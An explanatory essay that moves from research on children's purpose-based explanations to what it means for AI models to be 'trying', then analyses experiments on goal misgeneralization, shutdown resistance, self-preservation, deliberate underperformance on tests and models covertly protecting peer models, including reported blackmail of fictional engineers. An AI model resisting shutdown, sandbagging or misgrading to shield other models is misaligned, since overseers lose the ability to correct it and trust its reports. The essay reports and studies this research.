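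Ignorance of causes would also explain some differences between people who hear the same words. Casler and Kelemen (2008) used the method of the rock study with two groups of Roma adults from one community in Romania. Those with little or no schooling in science were more likely to endorse purposes for non-living natural things than those who had gone to school. Lombrozo, Kelemen and Deborah Zaitchik found in 2007 that people with Alzheimer's disease accept more purposes than others their age, though the patients had presumably once known better explanations. These results support Kelemen's view that people fall back on purposes, but they don't show that these people believe in a designer. Schooling may also teach people what kind of answer to give to a scientific question, as the discussions of cartoons did.

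Margaret Evans studied beliefs about design more directly by asking children in the American Midwest how the very first sun bear got here on earth. A "how" question is hard to read as asking about purpose, but about 70% of the eight- to ten-year-olds gave a creationist answer in their own words, including those whose families were not fundamentalist Christians. Many children therefore do believe that somebody made the animals, though they may well have heard this from adults, and they need not believe the same about rocks.

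Kelemen and DiYanni looked for a connection between belief in purpose and belief in design in 55 children at two London schools. They asked why things such as the first ever thunderstorm, river and monkey had existed, first letting the children answer freely and then offering a purpose and a physical cause. Finally, they asked whether someone or something had made each thing or whether it had just happened. The children readily gave purposes for both living and non-living things, and said that animals as well as artifacts had a designer. Their ideas about purpose in nature were related to their ideas about design.

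If children who gave purposes were only describing how things are used, their answers would have no particular reason to be connected with belief in a maker. This connection is therefore better evidence for Kelemen's strong interpretation than any percentage of purpose answers. It is not conclusive, because the questions about a maker always came last, and a child who had just said that the first river existed so that animals could drink might have wanted to be consistent. The researchers chose that order because asking about a maker first could have suggested purposes.

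In adults, the connection between religious belief and accepting unwarranted purposes looks weak. Roberts and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 in their online group and no significant correlation among the students.

The wording of "What is X for?" explains much of why so many answers name a purpose, and most of the purposes that children name could be mere uses. The wording does not explain why first graders chose a purpose for rocks and ponds 71% of the time, while adults who read the same question did so 11% of the time. Differences in knowledge could account for much of that gap. The evidence that children believe in a designer is narrower. It consists mainly of the London study and the children who said that tigers were made for something when they could have said that walking is just what tigers do.

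A test that avoids the word "why" would help show whether children believe that rivers exist for a purpose. Kelemen suggests that if they do, they may regard a river too dirty for animals to drink from as broken, like a refrigerator that no longer keeps food cold. A child who only knows what rivers are useful for should say that the refrigerator is broken but the river is just dirty.

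## What it means to say a model is "trying" to do something

People also ask why-questions about AI models, and they often answer by saying what a model is "trying" to do. One person says a chatbot is only trying to predict the next word, and another says it is trying to help. Whether they disagree depends on what each means by "trying".

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text, divided into words or pieces of words called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model on a huge collection of text while a program adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. The accuracy of these predictions is the training objective, the quantity that training adjusts the model to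 improve. Developers then adjust the weights further, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and the program makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. To run the finished model, a program gives it some text, picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights don't change while the model runs.

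"It is trying to do X" can report four different facts:

- Training rewarded X, or things that led to X (origin).
- The computation carries out X, step by step (process).
- The system steers towards X, changing what it does when something gets in the way (purpose).
- Its makers or users want it for X (their purpose).

Even for a thermostat, how it works, what it steers towards, what its owner wants it for and whether it was trained are separate questions. A strip of metal bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. The thermostat steers the room towards 20 degrees, since the heating runs for longer if someone opens a window. Its owner may want it to save money, and nobody trained it. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) argues that the metal strip explains how the thermostat responds to temperature, which is no reason to doubt that the response is systematic.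 Steering in this sense doesn't require beliefs or feelings, and one can test for it by disturbing the system and seeing whether it compensates.

### "It is only trying to predict the next token"

This slogan starts from something true. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a language model in one sentence as a machine that predicts the next token. How much more of the slogan is true depends on what "trying" means and on whether the model has been trained further since pretraining.

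| What "trying" reports | After pretraining only | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| What training rewarded | True | True of the first stage only |
| What the computation does | True of the output, but says nothing about the steps | The same |
| What the system steers towards | Doubtful | Mostly false |
| What people want it for | Sometimes true, though developers mostly want to train it further | False, since people want answers, code and so on |

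Rewarding a model for predicting the next token also affects how it handles text further ahead. When the training program adjusts the weights, errors on later tokens also change the calculations the model makes at earlier ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) uses this to explain why models compute things that don't help with the token immediately ahead. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if a test can distinguish a model's longer passages from real text, the model's next-token error can be lowered. Training that keeps lowering the error therefore also makes whole passages more realistic.

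Saying that a model "predicts the next token" describes its output but not the process that produces it, just as saying that a clock "moves its hands" doesn't explain how the clock works. "Predict" also means something different after pretraining. In pretraining, there is a real next token that the model's prediction can match, but when a chatbot writes an answer, there is no next token until the program picks one.

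It is doubtful that even a purely pretrained model steers towards accurate prediction, because the text it learned from was already written and nothing it did could make that text easier to predict. Similarly, a barometer can be accurate about the weather without doing anything to make its forecasts come true. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) moves from origin to purpose when it describes a model as having an "implicit preference" for minimising next-token loss, the measure of error in pretraining. Its evidence is that models use any helpful hint in their instructions. But training favoured weights that made good use of earlier text, which explains this behaviour without a preference for low loss.

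Later training changes more than a model's style. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that pretraining does not penalise a false continuation if it is likely, whereas later training can select against false answers because they are false. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found that models trained on human feedback had become worse at predicting the next token of arbitrary documents. Saying that these models now predict their own answers instead does little to defend the slogan, because "predicting" an answer that nobody has written yet means little more than writing it.

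In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), Kelsey Piper describes asking GPT-2, a small, old model that had only been pretrained, who was the president in 1880. It treated the question as the start of a sentence and continued it with "and the first president ever to resign under fire". Current chatbots, which have been trained further, answer the question. One reader objected that models are next-token predictors at every stage of production, and that later training only shifts their predictions.

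Piper and her reader can both be right about that, since she is describing what later training rewarded and he is describing the form of the output. But they disagree about origin. Piper thinks almost all of the intelligent behaviour comes from later training, while her reader thinks almost all of the information comes from pretraining. Researchers can investigate both claims by comparing a model before and after its later training.

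Whether "trying" fits also depends on which system the sentence is about. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM agent as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it writes and feeds back the results. GeneGPT, an example in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026), scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genes because its model could look things up in databases. Models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. At each step the model in the loop still gives only next-token probabilities, but the loop as a whole may steer towards an answer, for instance by running another search when one fails.

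### Two arguments from biology

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that the slogan calling an AI a next-token predictor confuses levels. He describes people as the result of nested optimisation processes. Evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction, and the genome builds a brain that learns from experience. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensations and adjusting itself to predict them better. But a woman adding three and three is not thinking about reproduction or her next sensation. In this comparison, AI companies correspond to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding. A model that learned arithmetic by predicting text may therefore just be doing arithmetic.

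He supports this with research by the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Nobody could have worked out Claude's method from the training objective. Claude represents quantities, such as the running character count, as positions on spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves.

Alexander is right that explaining a model's origin doesn't reveal its process. His example is weaker evidence that the model is doing something other than predicting, because a line break is a token and Claude uses the curves to predict it. The comparison with evolution also makes training and use look further apart than they are. A chatbot doing a sum is still producing next-token probabilities, which is what pretraining scored, whereas a person doing a sum isn't reproducing. Alexander admits that the comparison is slightly off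 and that predictive coding is a closer match for next-token prediction, but that version of the argument depends on a theory of how the brain learns.

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) begin with products whose uses changed. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children started playing with it and its makers added colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water, but many people use it as a lubricant. Its makers don't seem to have changed the basic formula for that use, so the philosophers say it is still just a water displacer. They think chatbots are like Play-Doh because developers later trained them to answer questions.

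Their verdict on WD-40 is debatable, because in the wind-chime experiments a town's new use for an object changed people's view of what it was for, even though nobody had redesigned it. The argument about chatbots doesn't depend on that verdict, since later training did change the weights. But the argument applies only to models that have had such training, and it addresses what they are for without settling what they compute.

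Grzankowski and colleagues' second argument is an analogy with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which holds that natural selection acts only on genes. Critics point out that genes spread only through organisms, which live or die as wholes. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, whose dealings with the world affect what gets copied. The analogy compares tokens to genes, and sentences and paragraphs to organisms. Next-token prediction explains how a model assembles a paragraph, but not the organisation that makes the paragraph a sensible answer.

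They ask why one model is good at questions about baseball in the 1970s and bad at explaining how to whisk an egg, while another is the reverse. "It predicts the next token" can't explain this contrast under Lipton's condition, because it is equally true of both models. But a defender of the slogan can easily reply that the two models were trained on different text. The analogy shows that next-token prediction is an incomplete explanation, but not that a model does something else as well.

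### How the objective still shows

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) offers a stronger argument than the slogan does for thinking that the training objective limits a model. It takes "a teleological approach", starting from the problem the model was trained to solve and working out how a system shaped by that problem should behave. Next-token prediction depends on how probable different pieces of text are, so a model trained on it should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where the answer's frequency ought to make no difference.

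*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that when GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. When it had to decode a simple cipher, it was right 51% of the time if the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words. No developer or user wanted GPT-4 to count 30 letters more accurately than 29, but what pretraining rewarded explains the pattern well.

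Training a language model to reason can make its accuracy depend less on how probable the text involved is, but might not fully remove that dependence, according to McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. They tested o1, which OpenAI had trained further to reason before answering. It did better than earlier models, but it was still more accurate when the text was probable, and it wrote less reasoning in those cases.

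These results show that the pretraining objective can be evidence about a model's behaviour long after pretraining has ended. People who dismiss the objective as mere history would lose that evidence. But GPT-4 and o1 are both old models now, so the results don't show how much of the effect remains in the models of late 2026. They also don't establish a limit on what a model can learn.

### The agent that ran past the coin

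The senses of "trying" are easier to separate in a much simpler system. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent on many such levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

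In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's better dodging could account for the small difference. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and collected it only when it was on the way.

"Why did the agent run past the coin?" can mean why it didn't stop for the coin, or why it didn't die at the first obstacle, as a badly trained agent would. Each of these questions has an answer in terms of purpose, process and origin.

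| Reading | Rather than stop for the coin | Rather than die at an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | In training, running right always led to the coin | Agents that hit obstacles in training got no coin |
| Process | The moves it computes depend very little on where the coin is | The moves it computes do depend on where the obstacles are |
| Purpose | It steers to the right, and the coin is not what it is after | It can't keep going right if it is dead |

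"Because training rewarded the coin" is a true but bad answer to the question about stopping. Langosco's team also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Even when only 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, agents were much better at going for a moved coin. All of these agents were rewarded for getting the coin, so the coin's fixed position in training, not the reward, explains why one agent ran past it and another didn't. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) got a similar result by varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level, after which the agent could find it anywhere.

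Establishing the agent's purpose took another experiment. An agent that always runs to the end of a level might be steering to the right or towards the wall there. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

The same test shows that different parts of an agent can suggest different goals. The agent has an "actor" that chooses the moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is coming and helps to train the actor. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, with no discernible difference whether or not the coin was there. A researcher who looked only at the critic would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

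It is fair to ask whether an agent that runs right and jumps over things is steering towards anything, or just has a habit. Langosco and colleagues propose a way to decide. Let τ be the path an agent takes. They compare p_agt(τ), the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some reward, with p_dev(τ), its probability if the agent is a mere device with no goal. The agent has learned the wrong goal if it earns little reward and, on average,

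p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

On a small grid, a path that led to the goal's former location had a calculated probability of 0.9999 of coming from something with a goal. The probability was 0.07 for a path from a policy that had memorised a route and got lost when its starting point moved. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds, so the claim about the coin game is based on watching what the agent does.

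The maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues is better evidence of steering. An agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and when the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. The mazes were new each time, so no fixed series of turns would have worked. Even this doesn't show that the agent plans its route internally. The researchers state that their work does not demonstrate that a network has learned to run its own optimisation process.

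What an agent is trying to do doesn't depend on what people wanted it for. The game's designers wanted agents to collect the coin, but Langosco's team wanted to find out whether training could produce the wrong goal, so an agent that missed the coin was a success for them.

### Sorting the questions for machines

Two groups of researchers have borrowed schemes from the study of animals and minds to separate such questions. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) adapts Tinbergen's four questions about animal behaviour to machines. For a driverless car, the mechanism includes its driving algorithms and sensors, and the development of its behaviour includes its training data and its engineers' changes. The function is how the behaviour serves particular people, which affects whether developers keep and copy it. The evolutionary history is how designs and code pass from one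 system to another, for example when companies share software.

This is helpful when commercial pressure shapes a machine in ways nobody planned. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that cars that don't put their own passengers first may sell less well. In a 2019 Quanta Magazine interview, *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, Rahwan imagines a carmaker whose vehicles kill far fewer passengers than others but twice as many pedestrians. Tests of the car's components might not reveal this, but a study of its behaviour on the road would. If the pattern persisted because such cars sold well, then protecting passengers by putting pedestrians at greater risk would be part of the behaviour's function, even if no training objective included it and no engineer intended it.

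But "function" here means what serves people and gets copied, so the scheme has no separate place for what a machine itself steers towards. The coin agent's tendency to run right would have to go under mechanism, as a chicken's wish to get away from the farmer does in Tinbergen's scheme. Training is also hard to classify. It selects among possible settings of the weights, rather as natural selection acts on genes, yet Rahwan and colleagues put it under development. A machine can therefore be shaped by two kinds of selection, by a training objective and by a market, which may favour different things.

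Ku and colleagues use three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for any system that processes information. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers how these are physically realised, which for a language model means its artificial neurons and weights. In Claude's case, the problem is to predict the line break, keeping count of the characters is part of the algorithm, and the implementation is the activity of the artificial neurons that produces the spiral curves. Marr's scheme thus separates the algorithm from its implementation, while the process reading combines them, though Ku and colleagues accept that the line between the two is blurred in neural networks.

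They place the training objective at the computational level because it is the one thing people understand well about a model. This makes predictions like the one about 29 and 30 possible. It also conflates the problem a model was trained to solve with the problem the finished model solves, and the two may differ. Someone who applied this method to the coin agent, and took "collect the coin" as the problem, would have wrongly expected it to stop for a coin in the middle of the level.

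The prediction holds if we describe the problem more fully, as earning reward on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end. Running right and going for the coin are then equally good solutions, so the objective doesn't determine which of them the agent learned, and someone had to move the coin to find out.

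## The dispute over why some models resist shutdown

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that in tests some language models interfered with a shutdown in order to finish a task. The phrase "in order to finish a task" already answers "why?" by giving a purpose. The headline of Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* offered a different purpose, a new "survival drive". Others explained the behavior by the wording of the instructions or by how the models had been trained.

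| Answer | Reading | What would count in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| The model was trying to finish its task | Purpose | It stops resisting if the shutdown comes after the task |
| The instructions didn't say whether the task or the shutdown came first | Process | It stops resisting once they do |
| The model was trying to keep itself in existence | Purpose | It resists more when shutdown means deletion, with the task unchanged |
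| Training rewarded finishing tasks more than following instructions | Origin | It resists more as that kind of training goes on |

A model could resist shutdown because it was trying to finish its task, because its instructions were unclear and because of how it was trained, all at once. The explanation that it was trying to survive is different because it competes with the first one. Both describe the model's goal, although a model might have both goals.

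### What clearer instructions changed

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar test in 2025, mostly on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the original wording, the model complied at once in only 7% of runs. When the instructions warned that a shutdown might come and told the model to allow it, the figure was 84%. When they added that this took priority over everything else, and spelled out how to comply, it was 100% of 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the clearer wording. (The 7% makes Gemini look more defiant than it was, since even trying to hand in its answers early counted as resistance.)

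The researchers then restored the unclear wording but moved the shutdown to after the task, and all three models complied every time. So the unfinished task explains why the models resisted halfway through rather than at the end, and the unclear priorities explain why they resisted under one wording rather than another. The two explanations address different foils for the same behaviour, and neither makes the other less likely.

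Rajamanoharan and Nanda also told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. With the clearer instructions, the models still complied every time. This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in those models. It is weaker evidence against a mild one, because a model might tend somewhat to avoid deletion and still put a direct order first, as the researchers accepted.

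Schlatter and colleagues work at Palisade Research, a group that studies the abilities and motivations of AI systems. Its director, Jeffrey Ladish, replied that Palisade had never claimed that the models had a survival drive, and that he and Nanda agreed about the main cause. The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, which introduces an interview with Ladish, summarises his explanation as a strong drive to complete tasks. That summary is fair, but Palisade did list survival behaviour among the possible reasons in an update quoted by Live Science. It said that neither this nor unclear instructions could be the whole explanation. It thought the most likely reason was that reinforcement learning had taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully.

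Palisade's other reply was that clearer instructions had not worked on every model. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), an instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in xAI's Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others cut its resistance to 2%. Yet Live Science reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under the same kind of instruction. The instruction's position probably explains the difference, since Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

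Neither explanation accounts well for that result. The sentence is equally clear in both places, so ambiguity alone can't explain the result, but it is also hard to see why a drive to survive would depend on where the sentence was.

Ladish added that finding a prompt that removes a behaviour doesn't show much. He thought people could find prompts to remove or produce almost any behaviour if they searched enough, so it matters how hard they had to look. He said Palisade came across shutdown resistance on about its second attempt.

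### Nanda and Habryka

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the DeepMind results appeared, thought they did not address what was interesting about the behaviour. He was concerned with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to take some of the same steps, because those steps help with almost any goal. The standard example is staying switched on. He argued that a model that backs down when firmly told to may still have followed this reasoning but given the instruction more weight.

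Nanda replied in the comments by separating a narrow version of the idea from a general one. In the narrow version, a model resists shutdown because it would prevent the model from finishing its task. In the general version, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whatever it is doing. He thought the narrow version and ordinary instruction-following were enough to explain the results. The results didn't rule out the general version, but he no longer counted them as evidence for it.

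Habryka didn't accept the distinction. The narrow reasoning, repeated over many tasks, was what worried him. A model could resist shutdown without a lasting goal or any sense of itself, because in each new session it could work out that being switched off would interfere with its task.

Up to this point, Nanda and Habryka were largely answering different questions. Nanda wanted to know why these models resisted in this setting, and whether the experiment had added any evidence of a general drive. Habryka wanted to know why systems given many different goals would resist. "Because the instructions were unclear" is a good answer to Nanda's question but a poor one to Habryka's. Nanda noticed this, and said that Habryka had expected instrumental convergence on conceptual grounds and still expected it, a position Nanda called reasonable but not very relevant to what Palisade's experiment had shown.

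Restating the questions doesn't end the argument, though. Nanda saw an important difference between a goal a model gets from its instructions and one it keeps across conversations. He argued that if people can set the goal for each session, they can also add a constraint that overrides it, such as never doing anything the model's creators would object to if they fully understood it. He expected this to get easier as models got better at understanding what people mean. Habryka thought such instructions would fix only particular behaviors. Telling a model to allow shutdown might stop it from resisting shutdown, but not from reporting its user to the government. He also expected training on longer tasks to strengthen the reasoning he was worried about.

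The two men disagree about what future systems will do, and they would still disagree if they used every word in the same sense. One test would be to give models a general constraint that names no particular behaviour, look for unwanted behaviour that nobody had listed, and repeat this as developers train models on longer tasks. If the constraint kept working, that would support Nanda's position. When another commenter asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have stopped the resistance, Nanda said no, because the model couldn't tell what the user intended in such a strange situation. That answer already counts slightly against his position, because models at work will meet strange situations too.

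Thorstad identifies a gap on Habryka's side. Even if staying switched on helps a system achieve some goal, it doesn't follow that the system will resist shutdown, because it may have other goals, such as respecting what people want, that favor accepting shutdown. Habryka had made an exception for goals that directly conflict with self-preservation, so the question is how reliably developers can give systems such goals. Thorstad adds that an argument about catastrophe needs a stronger premise, that systems would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe, and notes that a catastrophe would itself frustrate a great many goals. In the shutdown tests, no model was about to cause any significant harm.

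### Telling survival from the task

The DeepMind test could show that instructions outweighed any wish to survive, but a survival motive might still appear where no clear order opposed it. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for one by changing what the agent stood to lose. It tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person left the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to hand its work to a replacement. In 26% of 6,944 episodes, the agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change. The paper calls this self-preservation whatever the reason for it, and its count includes agents that protested and then complied. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a general explanation of why models resist may not fit any particular model.

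In the scenarios where the researchers varied the pressures one at a time, agents justified resisting by citing their own fate in 10% of episodes and the task in 12%. Justifications based on the agent's fate fell to 3% when it faced a restriction instead of permanent deletion, and those based on the task fell to about 6% when the work would be covered without the agent. Each change left the other figure the same.

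Some of this is automatic, because an agent has no reason to complain about deletion when the scenario no longer includes it. Agents' actions are better evidence than their statements. Removing the threat of deletion halved the share of episodes in which an agent resisted and the change didn't happen, from 24% to 12%. In another comparison, agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a short knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score changed nothing.

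So the agents' own fate does affect their behavior in some cases, which the DeepMind result might have led readers to doubt. This still doesn't show that a model values its existence for its own sake. A model playing a threatened AI would also respond to the threat, and Zhang and colleagues make no claim about intent.

Migliarini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, used a test with no unfinished task. They asked models to choose between an existing system and a possible replacement, telling the model in some trials that it was the existing system and in others that it was the replacement. Models in the existing system's role tended to favour themselves when the replacement was only slightly better, and some chose the replacement as its advantage grew. In the replacement's role, most favoured themselves however small their advantage. Caution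 about changing systems could explain the first result, but not the difference between the roles, because it would apply equally in both. This is evidence that models favour whichever system they are told they are, at least in what they say they would choose.

### Models that protect other models

The explanation that models resist shutdown to finish their task is even weaker when resisting means doing the task badly. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) gave models jobs, such as grading another model's work, that would lead to the other model's shutdown if done properly. Nobody told them to protect the other model, but all eight sometimes did, for example by giving it better marks than it deserved. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and call the shutdown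 unethical, while the others mostly acted covertly.

Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reports two of the researchers' explanations for why some models resist shutdown. The models may be reproducing patterns learned from human data, in which people protect one another, or they may have a general aversion to harming other agents. The first explanation is about origin and the second about purpose, so they are compatible, and a model could well have learned the aversion from the human data. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team does not know the reason.

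The origin answer has to say which human text matters if it is to explain why a model protects its peer rather than grading it honestly. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios, for *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), that the result was unsurprising because "these models are trained on human data", but so are models that carry out the shutdown. Researchers could train copies of a model with more or less of a particular kind of text, such as stories of people shielding colleagues, and compare them.

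Changing who would be harmed tests the purpose answer. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, replaced the other model with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the amount of protection did not differ significantly between the two cases. This counts against a special loyalty among AIs, which the original researchers had also suggested as a possible explanation, and fits an aversion to harming anyone.

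Aversion to harm can't be the whole explanation, however. Models in the original study protected uncooperative peers less than cooperative ones, although shutdown would presumably harm both equally. In one of Zhang's scenarios, agents bent the rules to save an ordinary software tool from a cost cut at least as often as they did to save themselves (64% against 51%, not a statistically significant difference), even though a tool isn't an obvious victim. Perhaps the agents were protecting the tool's users, in which case resistance should fall when nobody depends on it.

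### Tests of where the behaviour came from

The replication also tested one small model, OLMo-3-7B, after each of three stages of its later training. The combined rate of protective behaviour hardly changed (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1), so the last two stages apparently did not create it. The researchers couldn't test the model straight after pretraining, because it could not yet use the tools, so the behaviour could have come from pretraining or from the first stage after it.

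*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that pretraining text matters. Models pretrained on extra documents about AIs behaving badly showed more misaligned behaviour, while extra documents about AIs behaving well cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The models were small, and the study measured misaligned behaviour in general rather than resistance to shutdown.

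In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) asked why Claude 4 had blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Later training might have accidentally encouraged this, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with expectations from pretraining, probably from science fiction. They favour the second explanation. Training on documents about the company's principles for Claude, together with stories of well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. But a remedy can work without reversing the cause, as aspirin does for a headache, so this is weaker evidence about origin than an experiment in which adding the suspected cause increases the behaviour.

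Kutasov and colleagues also found that the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning, which they took as evidence that reinforcement learning wasn't the source of the blackmail. Palisade blames reinforcement learning for resistance to shutdown, but that is a different behaviour, and the models that showed it most came from other companies. To test Palisade's explanation directly, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, some of which include an order to stop early. One copy would be rewarded for finishing regardless of the order, and the other only for stopping when told. If Palisade is right, the first copy should resist shutdown more, including on kinds of task not used in training.
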